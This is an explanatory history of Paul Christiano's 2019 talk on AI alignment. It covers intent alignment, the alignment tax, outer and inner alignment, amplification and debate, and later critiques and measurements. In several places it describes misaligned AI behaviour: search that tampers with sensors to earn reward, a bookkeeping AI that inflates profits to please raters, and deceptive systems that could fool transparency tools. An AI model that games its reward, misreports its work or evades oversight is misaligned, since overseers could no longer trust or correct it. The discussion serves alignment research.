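# Paul Christiano's 2019 talk "Current work in AI alignment" and the idea of an alignment tax

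## 2016 to 2018: separating what an AI is trying to do from how well it does it

In 2019 Paul Christiano, then a researcher at the AI company OpenAI, gave a talk at EA Global San Francisco, an effective altruism conference, on how to divide the problem of making advanced AI go well. In the published version, *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), he separates what an AI system is trying to do from how well it does it, and surveys ways to reduce the "alignment tax", the extra cost of an aligned system over an unaligned one. The term has stayed in use, and the Effective Altruism Forum's topic page *Alignment tax* credits him with distinguishing between paying the tax and reducing it.

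Both ideas go back to Christiano's writing of the previous three years. He worked out much of his thinking publicly, on a blog about alignment. He came to the subject from theoretical computer science, finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2017 and went to OpenAI, where he later ran the language model alignment team, according to the biography accompanying his AXRP podcast interview (2021). By the time of the talk he was also a research associate at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and a board member of Ought, an organisation that studied how people break hard questions into easier ones, as Bergal (2019) notes in *Paul Christiano on the safety of future AI systems*.

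### Objectives, rewards and human feedback

A modern AI system is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. Developers train the network rather than writing its behaviour line by line. They choose a training objective, which measures how well the network is doing, and a program repeatedly adjusts the values to improve that measure. In reinforcement learning, the system takes actions, its results are scored with a number called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works well for chess, where the rules determine who has won, but much less well for a request like "help me run this company", because nobody knows how to write down the scoring rule.

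Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the written rule with human judgement. People compare or rate samples of the system's behaviour, a second network learns to predict their judgements, and developers train the system to produce outputs that the second network scores highly. Christiano was first author on the 2017 paper that researchers commonly cite for the method.

RLHF works only when people can judge what the AI does. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, point out that some tasks are too complicated for a person to evaluate, and that training on a proxy chosen because it is easy to specify can produce poor or misaligned behaviour. They propose iterated amplification, which builds a training signal for a hard problem by combining solutions to easier subproblems. In OpenAI's announcement of the work,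 Christiano and Amodei describe it as related to debate, another method for supervising tasks that people cannot perform or judge directly, and say that they had so far explored these methods only in a preliminary way.

Choosing a good objective does not determine what the trained system will try to do. Christiano's favourite example is that evolution optimised humans for reproductive fitness, but humans mostly want other things.

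### The definition of April 2018

Christiano took a while to settle on his terms. In *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* (2016), he used the three words for increasingly specific problems. "Control" came from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, and "alignment" then meant understanding how to build systems that share human preferences. Some people disliked the word "control". In a 2017 email discussion with several people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group in Berkeley, one of them, Rob Bensinger, suggested "alignment" for what Bostrom calls the second principal-agent problem, getting the AI to act on behalf of the people who built it. Christiano adopted the word.

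Christiano explained what he meant by alignment in a post called "Clarifying 'AI alignment'" on 7 April 2018. He republished it that November in *Iterated Amplification* (2018), a sequence he curated on the AI Alignment Forum. He defined an AI as aligned with an operator if it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. By the time of the talk, he was calling this intent alignment.

Christiano compares an aligned AI to a human assistant who is doing their best for a person, H. The assistant might misunderstand an instruction, fail to foresee a bad side effect because they know too little about the world, or foresee it without realising that H would mind. They might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Christiano still counts the assistant as aligned, because alignment concerns motives, while knowledge and ability belong to competence. Teaching the assistant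 more about H would make them better at helping without making them more aligned.

In the post's main example, A believes that H likes apples and goes out to buy some, but H prefers oranges. Whether A is trying to do what H wants depends on how that phrase is read. On the *de re* reading, it refers to the particular thing H wants, so A is not trying to do what H wants, because H wants oranges and A is buying apples. On the *de dicto* reading, it describes A's aim in general terms, "whatever H wants", so A is trying to do what H wants but is mistaken about what that is. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading. It follows that an aligned AI also has to judge when to check with H. It should weigh how much the choice matters to H, how sure it already is, and how annoying the question would be, and it can get that judgement wrong too and still be aligned.

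The definition therefore excludes working out which goals are right and correcting an AI's moral and psychological errors, except as far as that is needed to get the AI to try to do what its operator wants. It also excludes containment, such as locking a hostile system in a secure box. *Paul's research agenda FAQ* (Zhu, 2018), which Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, says he was not promising assistants that could, for example, prevent nuclear wars or make centuries' worth of philosophical progress. He hoped for a tool that would help people do such things themselves.

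Christiano called the definition "extremely imprecise". Nobody had a settled way to apply words like "intention" or "motive" to a machine, and the evolution example shows why one cannot infer a system's motive from its training objective alone. He thought the phrase "what H wants" was even worse. He expected someone to find a more precise concept, though perhaps only after much more progress on the problem itself. He also acknowledged that asking whether a very weak system is trying to do what H wants may be meaningless, since an assistant that cannot recognise H can hardly be for or against H.

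### The argument with Wei Dai

Other people were already using "alignment" more broadly. On Arbital, a wiki where people from MIRI set out their ideas, "AI alignment" meant the study of how to build advanced machine intelligences so that "running them produces good outcomes in the real world". An AI that did great harm by faithfully serving a confused operator would not be aligned in this sense, though it could be in Christiano's.

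Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, took up the difference in the comments when the post was republished in November 2018. He read Christiano as proposing a new way to divide the problem, into motivation and competence. The familiar approach, which Shah called the definition-optimization decomposition, was to define the behaviour one wants, typically as a utility function that assigns every outcome a number, and then build something that optimises it. Shah preferred the new split, mainly because it put the urgent difficulty into one part, motivation. He argued that an AI that is trying to help may make mistakes but is much less likely to cause human extinction, whereas a slightly wrong definition can go very badly once a powerful optimiser acts on it. He also said he could imagine a person who was sincerely trying to help him, but not one who knew how to derive optimal behaviour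 for his goals. Shah admitted that the split was informal, that few people had worked within it, and that many researchers would expect any sufficiently intelligent system to look like a utility maximiser, though he did not find that last argument compelling.

Wei Dai, an independent researcher, agreed that the split might be useful but objected to the ranking that came with it. Helping people better understand their own values and defending those values against manipulation by other AIs now fell under competence, which suggested that they could wait. Dai thought both were crucial and urgent. He said that even a well-meaning AI might damage people's values. It could give people power faster than their moral development could keep up, offer them entertainments they could not resist, or respond to a good-faith request for moral advice with an argument that was wrong but extremely persuasive.

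The objection is a good one because none of these cases requires a bad motive. Zhu had in effect already conceded the point in the guide, which describes an assistant that accidentally leads its operator to a terrible conclusion through reasoning the operator approves of at every step. Zhu calls this potentially severe and says that Christiano was not aiming to prevent such outcomes.

Shah replied that a well-motivated AI would easily see that it should help people understand their values, and that it should take no irreversible, high-impact action until they did. He was less hopeful about defending against manipulation, which probably takes great competence that there may be no time to acquire, but he thought that problem was further off. Dai answered that although the need to help is easy to see, helping is hard. He also doubted that "high-impact" means much before people know what they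 value. For example, someone who turned out to care only about preventing suffering might decide that every year not spent opposing space colonisation had been an irreversible loss.

Christiano conceded that it is bad to use "a definitional move" to raise or lower the priority of research, and that he should not have written that he disliked the broader definition partly because it included less urgent problems. Later in the thread he took some of this back, saying the wording had more or less reflected what he meant. The narrow term was meant to refer to a single high-priority problem, without implying that it covered all of them.

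Christiano also explained his priorities with a rough calculation. He put the chance of solidly superhuman AI within 20 subjective years at more than one in three, and guessed that in those scenarios alignment failure destroys about 20 per cent of the value of the future. A third of 20 per cent, spread over 20 years, is roughly 0.3 per cent a year. He thought work on how society's values change was perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. Dai thought alignment failure and the corruption of values were comparable dangers, each above 20 per cent given superhuman AI on that timescale. These figures were all guesses, and the two men disagreed more about the odds than about what to do. Dai counted some 20 full-time researchers on motivation and none on the corruption of values, and said that even Christiano's ratio called for at least two. Christiano agreed that ten to one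 was about right.

Dai also objected that the split between motivation and competence is not clean. In his example, a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H is given a superintelligent question-answering machine, an oracle, to make it more capable. The imitation carelessly asks an unsafe question, and the oracle, in answering, begins to pursue some harmful end. Shah first called this a failure of competence, since the imitation was not trying to cause the disaster. When pressed about the system as a whole, he said he would rather not apply the distinction to several agents at once. Christiano was willing to apply it, and judged the combination unaligned in any situation where the person would ask such a question. His own proposal, amplification, also builds roughly this kind of system, a person consulting powerful AI helpers.

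Shah and Christiano had good reasons to treat an AI's motives as a separate problem that people could work on before anyone had a complete theory of human values. Dai showed that calling this "the alignment problem" doesn't establish how urgent other problems are, and his oracle example is a real difficulty for anyone who wants to classify every failure as one of either motive or competence. They nearly agreed on terminology. Christiano suggested "beneficial AI" for the broad topic and "alignment" for the narrow one, and Dai thought this was the best choice on the merits if everyone could coordinate on it.

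### Aligned AI has to compete

An AI that tries to help is of limited use if nobody runs it. Christiano remarked in these years that it is easy to avoid building an unsafe AI, since one can always build a spreadsheet instead, and that the important question is how much one gives up for safety. According to Zhu, his goal was assistants that only try to help their operators and are competitive with unaligned alternatives.

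Christiano gave the reasoning in "Prosaic AI alignment", a November 2016 post. He used "prosaic AI" to mean AI as capable as people that needs only more of the methods already in use, with no new ideas about how intelligence works. He gave it at least a 10 per cent chance. He imagined developers using reinforcement learning to run a company entirely by software, with profit as the reward. At first its owners and the law could keep it in check. A much stronger version might outcompete human firms at making widgets, influencing governments and extorting rivals, and no one had a method ready for making it represent its shareholders' real interests. People could agree to use only handicapped systems that they can control, but anyone who quietly skimps on the agreement gains an advantage. If the systems are powerful enough, a few defectors may overtake the honest majority.

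In 2018, Christiano said that competitive pressure was, in some sense, the only reason there is a problem. He quickly qualified this, saying the problem might still be a third as large without that pressure, because people want nicer things next year whether or not they have rivals.

"An unaligned benchmark", from March 2018, proposes picking a specific AI design that might be dangerous and trying to build a safe version that performs nearly as well. Christiano's example combines a model that predicts what the AI will observe after each action, a reward model trained on human scores, and a search procedure that looks ahead for sequences of actions that will score highly, like that of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program. He expected the search to find plans that produce good-looking observations without good results, for instance by tampering with the sensors. The trained networks might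 also learn wrong goals that happen to give good results in training, then pursue them effectively in new situations. He argued that the further a safe version falls short of the benchmark, the more pressure everyone will face to give up on alignment and accept the risk.

Christiano wanted the extra cost of alignment to be sublinear, meaning that its share of total resources shrinks towards zero as systems become more powerful. For example, if the cost grew with the square root of the budget, it would take 10 units out of 100 but only 100 out of 10,000, a fall from 10 per cent to 1 per cent. He did not know whether this was achievable. He preferred a strict target because it is fairly easy to tell whether a method is competitive in principle, but very hard to predict how uncompetitive a costly one will be.

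Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, had meanwhile tried to estimate how much development time alignment would add. His *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* (2017) compares two projects with the same ideas and similar computing power. One hurries where it can but stays careful enough to keep its chance of success above 25 per cent, while the other cuts every corner and ends with an unaligned superintelligence. He claims that the careful project will normally need at least 50 per cent more time or two more years, whichever is less. The minimum delay is therefore one year if the reckless project takes two years, and two years if it takes four or more.

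Most of his support comes from ordinary engineering. NASA has written nearly bug-free code at, he estimates, a hundred times the usual cost per line, and much of the expense of a rocket goes into keeping it from exploding. He adds requirements specific to AI, including extra components for monitoring, human approval of every major step, and a rule that the system may optimise only those parts of itself that are small enough to be relatively safe and that its builders do not vitally need to understand in full. The analogies make some delay very plausible but tell us much less about how long it would be, since they range from modest overheads to a factor of a hundred, and the page contains no measurement of an AI project.

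Yudkowsky's estimate and Christiano's target led to different plans, though they do not strictly conflict. A first careful project could run late even if the relative overhead fell afterwards. According to Bergal, Christiano said he wanted aligned systems that could compete with unaligned ones, while MIRI was pursuing what he considered the less ambitious goal of a narrow aligned AI that does not destroy the world. Such a system can be slow if its builders are far enough ahead, but Christiano doubted that anyone would be. He expected the first developers of very powerful AI to work in a world already full of systems almost as good, where a delay of a year or two could lose them the lead.

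## 2019: the talk and its tree of problems

Christiano was on OpenAI's safety team when he gave the talk, and the video is dated 29 August 2019. On 13 October he posted the main slide on LessWrong, an online forum, as *AI alignment landscape*, and said he often wished people were clearer about some of the distinctions in it. The EA Forum's *Paul Christiano* page lists the transcript under 3 April 2020, so people often cite the talk as a 2020 work.

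The slide shows a tree. "Make AI go well" stands at the top, and each box lower down is one part of the box above it. Its main branches are:

- Make AI competent
- Make AI aligned
  - Pay the alignment tax (persuade developers and policymakers, negotiate agreements)
  - Reduce the alignment tax
    - Advance alignable algorithms
    - Make existing algorithms alignable
      - Planning
      - Deduction
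      - Learning
        - Outer alignment
          - Learn from a teacher (imitate, learn from feedback, infer preferences)
          - Go beyond the teacher (extrapolate, infer robust preferences, build a better teacher)
        - Inner alignment (adversarial training, transparency, verification)
- Cope with the impacts of AI

Christiano highlighted the boxes in the tree where he spent most of his time. He spent the most time on amplification, a way of building a better teacher. The path to it from the top of the tree goes through alignment, reducing the tax, making existing algorithms alignable, learning, and outer alignment.

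### Competence, alignment and impacts

In the talk, Christiano called intent alignment perhaps the minimal thing to want from an AI, that "at least it is trying". Most AI researchers already work on competence, and a more competent system is more dangerous if its aims are bad. Coping with impacts includes much of what people call AI policy. Aligned systems can still put people out of work or serve owners who are in conflict with one another, and governments and courts would have to deal with that.

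Shah (2019), in *[AN #74]: Separating beneficial AI into competence, alignment, and coping with impacts*, an issue of his newsletter on alignment research, agreed with Christiano about prioritizing alignment. He hoped that a well-motivated AI would check with people before doing anything irreversible. If it did, its motives would still have to hold up in every situation, but it would matter less whether its abilities did.

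Shah also noticed that policy work appears in two places on the tree, because people need to coordinate both to pay the tax and to handle AI's impacts. His example was GPT-2, an OpenAI text generator. Worries about its publication gave researchers time to develop detectors for machine-written text, and also led them to coordinate on when not to release a model. Shah counted the detectors as the sort of extra technical work the tax covers, and the coordination as handling impacts. One could as easily do the reverse, since a detector deals with the consequences of a model already in use.

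### The alignment tax

Wiktionary's entry *Alignment tax* gives the talk as the first attested use of the term and quotes Christiano's description of it as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment". He was describing a tension between having an AI that robustly tries to do what he wants and having one that is competent or intelligent. Christiano attributed the idea to Yudkowsky, whose 2017 estimate of how long a careful project would take measures the same sort of cost in years.

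The talk has no formula for the tax. A simple reconstruction is:

tax = (cost of the aligned system ÷ cost of an equally able unaligned system) − 1

Suppose an unaligned system costs $100 million and an equally capable aligned system costs $140 million. The alignment tax is then 40 per cent. If developers will pay at most 15 per cent extra for alignment, they will build the unaligned system. Persuasion or an agreement might make them willing to pay the full 40 per cent, or research might cut the aligned system's cost to $115 million. The two approaches could also be combined, for example if research cut the cost to $125 million and developers agreed to pay 25 per cent extra.

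Paying the tax means getting developers to accept the extra cost. One way is to persuade individual companies and policymakers to care enough about the problem. Another is to negotiate agreements. A company that would lose its customers if it alone spent 40 per cent more might accept the expense if its rivals had to spend it too. Each company would then gain by quietly spending less than agreed, the problem Christiano had described in 2016.

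The tax is a ratio, so reducing it means making aligned systems cheaper relative to unaligned ones. A better chip that halves both costs, to $70 million and $50 million, leaves the tax at 40 per cent. A discovery that cuts only the unaligned system's cost, from $100 million to $80 million, raises the tax to 75 per cent. General progress in AI therefore reduces the tax only if it benefits aligned systems more, which is why the EA Forum's page *Alignment tax* describes the technical work as "differentially" advancing alignable algorithms.

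LessWrong's page *Alignment tax* describes the two extremes. With no tax, aligning a system doesn't reduce its performance, so nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned version. With the maximum tax, aligning a system removes all its performance, so people must either deploy it unaligned or go without the benefits of AI. In the formula, the tax is zero in the first case and infinite in the second, because no amount of money would buy an aligned system of equal ability. According to the page, the real tax probably falls somewhere in between.

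The same tax can look small as a loss of performance and large as an extra cost. For example, a system's score on some test might rise by five points whenever its developers double their spending. An aligned version that scores five points lower on the same budget would then look only slightly worse, but its developers would have to spend twice as much to catch up, a tax of 100 per cent by the formula. The talk's phrase does not specify which of these to measure.

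### Choosing what to align

One way to reduce the tax is to work on kinds of AI that are easier to align. Christiano said developers could build systems that reason with models people understand, hold beliefs people can read, and act on those beliefs. Alternatively, they could optimise black boxes until they perform well. Someone who thinks the first kind is easier to align can reduce the tax by making it more competitive. Christiano said this view was not unusual among academics, and that it described MIRI's outlook.

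The alternative is to find aligned versions of the algorithms that developers already use. Nobody then has to build something that outperforms the black boxes, which were doing very well in 2019, but researchers have to align something they don't understand.

Christiano considered planning, deduction and learning as separate algorithms to align. A planning algorithm compares possible actions and picks the best by some standard. It can fail because the standard doesn't match what people want, or because it relies on a mistaken decision theory (a rule for choosing based on beliefs and goals). He said little about deduction, except to suggest that its failures might be more subtle.

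Deduction could be misaligned because someone has to choose the axioms and rules of inference, which determine everything that a valid deduction can reach. Similarly, a system that perfectly maximises a badly chosen reward is following its instructions, yet it is a standard example of an alignment failure. A program that only proves theorems is probably harmless because it takes no consequential actions, but that doesn't make it aligned.

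Christiano mostly had learning in mind. Shah observed that the levels of the tree above this one specify almost nothing about how an AI works, and he was unsure how well they would suit other kinds of system. He thought the division might be less useful for powerful deductive algorithms, depending on how they became powerful.

### Outer and inner alignment

Christiano divides alignment for a system that learns into two problems. Outer alignment is choosing a training objective that rewards the behaviour people want. Inner alignment is making sure that the trained system robustly pursues that objective, including in situations unlike those in training. Either can fail without the other, and the failures can look the same from outside.

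In an invented example, an AI keeps the books for a bakery that made a profit of £30,000 last year and also borrowed £20,000. The AI counts the loan as income, so it reports a profit of £50,000.

This could be a failure of competence, in which the AI is trying to report the true profit but does not recognise the payment as a loan. Better knowledge of accounting would fix this.

It could also be a failure of outer alignment. In that case, the AI can tell that the money is a loan, but its developers trained it on ratings from business owners who could not check the books and who liked reports of high profits. Counting loans as income earned good ratings, so the training objective rewarded the error. Teaching this AI more about accounting might only make its false reports harder to spot.

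Alternatively, the objective may have been fine. Suppose accountants checked every figure during training and rewarded only accurate reports, but all the businesses in the training data dealt in cash and had no debts. Profit then always equalled the rise in the bank balance, so an AI that aimed to report the rise in the balance would have earned the same rewards as one that aimed to report profit. When the bakery borrows money, its balance rises but its profit doesn't, and the AI reports the rise in the balance, even though it could explain the difference if someone asked. This is a failure of inner alignment, like the one in Christiano's evolution example.

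The developers could not tell from the wrong report alone which of these had happened. To find out, they would have to learn what the AI knew, what its training had rewarded, and how it behaved on other sets of books.

### Learning from a teacher

Outer alignment is easier when a teacher understands the task. The AI can imitate the teacher, learn from the teacher's feedback on its attempts (as in RLHF), or infer what the teacher wants from the teacher's behaviour and then pursue that (inverse reinforcement learning). Christiano noted that the last two approaches tend to need less data than imitation, which matters when the teacher's time is expensive.

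All of this depends on a teacher who can do the task or at least recognise when someone has done it well. In a 2018 interview, Christiano imagined an AI that proposes a design for a particle accelerator and defends it with an argument from physics that nobody can follow. People could approve the design and see what happens, or they could refuse whatever they don't understand and permanently give up many things the AI might do for them.

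Christiano regarded going beyond the teacher as roughly the hard part of outer alignment. One hope is extrapolation, in which the AI learns from cases the teacher understands and applies the same behaviour to cases the teacher does not. Learning systems in 2019 often did poorly in situations very different from their training, so extrapolation was a weak basis for trusting a system more capable than its teachers.

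Another hope is to infer people's robust preferences, which are what they really want rather than what they say or do. An AI could then pursue those preferences more skilfully than the people themselves. This is difficult because people make mistakes. If the bakery's owner never sets money aside for tax, she may not mind the penalties, or she may mind them but keep forgetting. Her behaviour fits both explanations, so an AI cannot infer her preferences from it without also assuming something about the mistakes she makes. If that assumption is wrong, the AI will capably pursue the wrong preferences.

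### Amplification and debate

A better teacher would let developers keep using imitation and feedback for tasks that no single person can judge. Researchers now usually call this "scalable oversight". Years after the talk, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* still placed most of the difficulty in the future. When it appeared, people could generally understand what models were doing by reviewing it directly, and they wanted help from AI mainly because the records were long.

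Amplification, which Christiano and two colleagues had proposed in 2018, starts from the idea that a group of people can answer harder questions than one person can. For example, someone who can't work out whether to buy a company may still be able to split the question into smaller ones about what the company earns, what it owes and whether its customers will stay. Others can split those questions further until each one is easy to answer.

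The training could go like this:

1. Developers train a first model to imitate the answers of one person working alone.
2. They give the person a harder question and, say, five copies of that model. The person splits the question into five parts, gives one to each copy and combines the answers.
3. They train a second model to imitate the combined answers.
4. They give the person five copies of the second model, and repeat.

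The second model stands in for a person with five helpers, or six people. The third stands in for a person whose five helpers each have five helpers, or 31 people (1 + 5 + 25). The fifth stands in for 781 people, but each round still needs only one person and five copies of the latest model. The limit of the process is an endless tree of people consulting people, which Christiano calls HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH". In another version, the person and the copies score the new model's answers, and developers train it to produce answers that score well.

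The arithmetic assumes that each model imitates its teacher perfectly, but in practice errors could build up from round to round. It also assumes that people can break hard questions into easier ones, which may not be possible for some questions, such as those that call for a sudden insight. Even if every helper is aligned and answers its own small question honestly, the combined answer could recommend something harmful that none of them was in a position to notice. The case for amplification therefore requires a further reason to think that combining the parts preserves alignment, and Dai's example of the well-meaning person with an oracle shows how it might not.

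Debate starts from a more familiar situation, which 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, describes in its notes to the 2018 interview. Someone wants to answer a difficult question but does not know enough. Experts who do know enough disagree, and the person has to judge between them.

In AI training, two systems take turns arguing opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The judge picks a winner, and training makes the winner's way of arguing more likely. One model can play both sides, much as a chess program learns by playing against itself. In the bakery's case, one side might claim a profit of £50,000, and the other would point to the £20,000 payment and produce the loan agreement. The judge could then settle the question by reading one document instead of a year of accounts.

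This works only if judging a debate is easier than taking part in one and lying is harder than exposing a lie. The loan agreement meets both conditions. They are much less certain to hold when a false claim is short and appealing but its refutation is long, or when the judge has a prejudice that one side can exploit. If they fail, training would reward whatever persuades the judge, whether or not it is true.

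The two methods differ mainly in who finds the right question. In amplification, the person has to work out how to split the problem and then combine the answers, while in debate the opposing system looks for the weak point and the person only has to judge it. Debate could therefore have an advantage on problems where people cannot find the useful subquestion. Amplification requires more of the person, but it does not depend on an argument between two systems that are both trying to win.

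### Tools for inner alignment

Even a perfect teacher would not solve the problem of the AI that learned to report the bank balance. Christiano said adversarial training, transparency and verification might help.

In adversarial training, a person or another AI searches for situations where the system behaves badly, and developers add those situations to its training. In the bookkeeper example, someone would invent accounts that include loans. The method depends on the search finding these situations, and a system might still behave badly on a real case after behaving well on every case that anyone can construct.

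Verification means trying to prove that a system satisfies some condition for every input in a given range. For instance, one might try to prove that adding a loan to the accounts never changes the reported profit. A proof would cover cases that no one had thought to test, but somebody first has to state the condition precisely. This is feasible for bookkeeping but much harder for a condition like "does what the owner wants".

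Transparency means looking inside the system to see what it is working out and why. In the newsletter that covered Christiano's slide, Shah also summarised an argument by Matthew Barnett that transparency tools might fail against a deceptive system, which could adapt to fool them. Barnett thought detecting deception would require a trained detector about as smart as the system it examined. Shah agreed with Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, who replied that the tools need not catch every possible deception if they can stop a system from becoming deceptive. Shah thought prevention could be much easier, provided that deception develops slowly during training.

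## 2019 to 2022: other researchers redraw the tree and measure the tax

When Christiano posted his slide in *AI alignment landscape*, Shah commented that it attaches a tax only to alignment, not to competence or to coping with AI's impacts. Competence hardly needs one, since developers pay for it anyway. Shah guessed that the impacts branch had no tax only for lack of space, and he expected the work there to take extra effort too, though perhaps not technical effort. For example, a company that delays a model for six months so schools can prepare for it would bear a cost even if the model were perfectly aligned.

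Christiano also observed that policy work appears on two branches of the tree and that the tree's upper levels might suit learning systems better than other kinds of AI. Within little more than a year, other researchers had raised questions about both points.

### Many people and many AIs

Intent alignment is a relation between one AI and one operator. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, argued that getting this relation right may not be enough to prevent human extinction. They classified "delegation", in which people hand tasks to AI systems, by the number of people and then the number of AIs. In single/single delegation, one person (or one institution that acts like one person) relies on one AI, while in multi/multi delegation, many people rely on many AIs.

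They expected the first situation to turn into the second soon after anyone built a powerful system that worked. Outsiders would want a share of control, and the creators might disagree about how to use the system. The creators could also sell copies for profit, and rival groups could work out how to build their own.

Many systems can do harm together even if no single one is at fault. Critch and Krueger gave the example of the stock market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which arose from trading algorithms run by competing firms. They also imagined a group that deploys an AI to manage machine learning projects. The AI is safe only because it lacks some key ability. A second group publishes an algorithm that supplies the ability, and the first group's AI finds it and becomes a system that neither group meant to build and nobody can stop.

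As an example of good coordination, Critch and Krueger noted that countries agreed to ban ozone-destroying chemicals only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. To show why the same might not happen with AI, they asked readers to suppose that in ten years, half of all people could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might speed up, but so might pollution and attempts to seize power. They argued only that people should study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before they need the results, and made no prediction.

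All this fits under "Cope with the impacts of AI" in Christiano's tree, so the disagreement was mostly about priorities. Critch sharpened it that November in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (2020), where he called contributions to alignment "generally unhelpful to existential safety". He reasoned that companies already have strong commercial reasons to build AI that understands and obeys its users, so outside help mainly speeds up deployment. He scored research on learning people's preferences 1 out of 10 for helpfulness, and research on making AI interpretable 8.

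Christiano replied that alignment reduces risk directly, because AI systems are less likely to competently do things that no one wants if developers can control what the systems are trying to do. He also described two "default" routes from aligning one AI with one person to managing many AIs and many people. Firms and governments could use the same techniques as individuals, and AIs that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He agreed that many important problems would remain. He thought improving institutions was one of the best things anyone could do, but doubted that computer scientists were the best people to do it.

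Vanessa Kosoy, another alignment researcher, saw difficulties with these routes. If a few AIs act for a whole population, someone still has to decide which instructions fairly represent everyone, and anyone who hijacks the channel that carries them gains enormous power. Critch later answered that "turning up the volume" on everybody's individual power doesn't make society healthier and might hasten its destruction. He wanted AI systems that fit into society and whose workings are open enough that outsiders can see the systems are beneficial and fair.

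Shah mostly sided with Christiano. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from failures of intent alignment at 10 per cent if nobody worked on the problem out of concern for the long-term future, and was inclined to rate the risk from many interacting systems about as high. But governments, courts and regulators already deal with conflicts among many parties, whereas alignment is a well-defined technical problem that researchers can work on without knowing what governments will do. Solving alignment would also help with the other problems. For example, anyone who wanted AI to treat a group of people fairly would benefit from knowing how to build an AI that aims at fairness as people understand it. But Shah was unsure which area he would recommend to someone with technical skills, because so few people worked on the risks from interacting systems.

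Critch's ranking depends on companies solving alignment for their own reasons, and Krueger, his co-author, did not believe they would solve it well enough or soon enough. Shah's position depends on institutions keeping up, and he acknowledged that nearly all his reasons for expecting this relied on there being no sudden jump in abilities like the one in the thought experiment.

### Koch's revised map

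By the end of 2020, Jack Koch, who was then studying the field, had redrawn Christiano's tree. He credited the talk as a main inspiration and called his version only marginally different. Koch had already written about Critch and Krueger's work in *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), where he observed that people could learn to make every self-driving car safe and still go extinct from the combined side effects of many AI systems.

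Koch's new map therefore places alignment under delegation, as the single/single case. He found it hard to say what it would mean for many AIs to be aligned with many people, but people already know roughly what it means for one group to delegate to another, because organisations often do it. He noticed that this fits imperfectly, because delegation is an activity and alignment is a property of a system. An AI could also be aligned in the sense of posing no threat and still be useless for the task someone delegates to it.

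Koch also added a box for "deconfusion research", MIRI's name for work that makes a subject clear enough to think about without constantly talking nonsense. Finishing this research, unlike the work in the other boxes, would not directly make any AI safer. He thought intent alignment itself needed some of this research, partly because it was unclear whether the idea applied to AI systems that are not agents.

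Koch did not understand why the tree included a box for deduction, since he thought people who disliked a valid conclusion should blame their choice of axioms. He wondered whether Christiano had meant induction, because Christiano had argued elsewhere that idealised induction could go subtly wrong. Shah was fairly confident that Christiano did mean deduction. He saw bad axioms and bad rewards as failures to translate what people want into a form that a machine will understand and act on.

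### The maze and the red arrow

Koch's last change concerned inner alignment, which in the talk means making sure that a trained system robustly pursues its training objective. He followed Hubinger's *Clarifying inner alignment terminology* (2020), which defines the term much more narrowly.

In the standard example, developers train an AI to solve mazes by rewarding it for reaching the end. In every training maze, a red arrow marks the end. The developers then test the AI on mazes where the arrow is somewhere else. The AI may go to the end or to the arrow, because both goals earned the same reward in training.

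If it goes to the arrow, it appears to pursue a different objective from the one it was trained on, which Hubinger calls a failure of *objective robustness*. If it heads for the end but gets lost because the new mazes are larger, that is a failure of *capability robustness*.

Hubinger uses *inner alignment* only for systems that carry out a search of their own. The maze AI might work this way, considering possible routes and choosing the one that best serves an internal goal, such as reaching something red. Hubinger calls such a system a mesa-optimizer, and it is inner aligned if its internal goal agrees with the training objective. The AI might instead have learned only a habit of moving towards red things, without searching. It would go to the same wrong place, and both cases would be failures of inner alignment by the talk's definition, but only the first would be by Hubinger's.

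His terms fit together as follows:

- Inner alignment gives objective robustness, in a system that searches.
- Outer alignment and objective robustness together give intent alignment.
- Intent alignment and capability robustness together give *impact alignment*, which means that the system does not in fact do things people would judge harmful.

The last step is close to Christiano's split between trying and succeeding. The wider idea of objective robustness also matches his definition of inner alignment better than Hubinger's narrow definition does. The wider idea matters in practice because a developer who looked only for an internal search with the wrong goal would miss the AI with the habit. When Koch drew his map, no one had demonstrated a mesa-optimizer in a modern learning system, so a definition that required one might have excluded every failure researchers could study.

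Shah used the terms differently and preferred not to divide them so finely. He expected performance to improve smoothly with more computing power, more data and larger models, with no clear line between a system that has the wrong objective and one that pursues the right objective badly. Another reader asked how to classify the failure of an AI researcher who means well and unwittingly builds a dangerous AI. The researcher's aims are good, so under Hubinger's scheme it must be a failure of capability robustness, but it is hard to say in what sense. The well-meaning assistant Christiano described in 2018 might make the same mistake, which Christiano counted as a lack of competence.

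### The first measurements

The talk discussed the alignment tax without giving figures. In 2021, Askell, Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic measured one in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*. They tested language models, which generate text by predicting what comes next, with and without a long prompt. The prompt was 4,600 words of invented conversations in which an assistant is always polite, helpful and accurate. The models ranged from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, the adjustable values in a network.

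On two tests of writing Python code, the prompt made the smaller models significantly worse, apparently by confusing them, but made the two largest models, with 13 billion and 52 billion parameters, noticeably better. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt lowered scores slightly, by a similar amount across model sizes. Changing the question format made a much bigger difference than adding the prompt.

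Askell and colleagues concluded that this kind of alignment imposes little tax on large models, but warned that stronger measures might impose more. The prompt was very mild, and two of them had written it without trying to optimise it. It took up more than half of the 8,192 tokens (words or pieces of words) that the models could read at a time and added computing work to every answer, neither of which the test scores reflect. The researchers could avoid this by training a model to behave as if the prompt were there, although people who compared the two chose the model with the actual prompt about 53 per cent of the time.

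OpenAI's InstructGPT, which Christiano helped develop, was a more serious test because it changed the model itself. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues started with GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, and smaller versions of it. They first trained the models on examples of good answers, then used RLHF with a reward model based on people's rankings of different answers.

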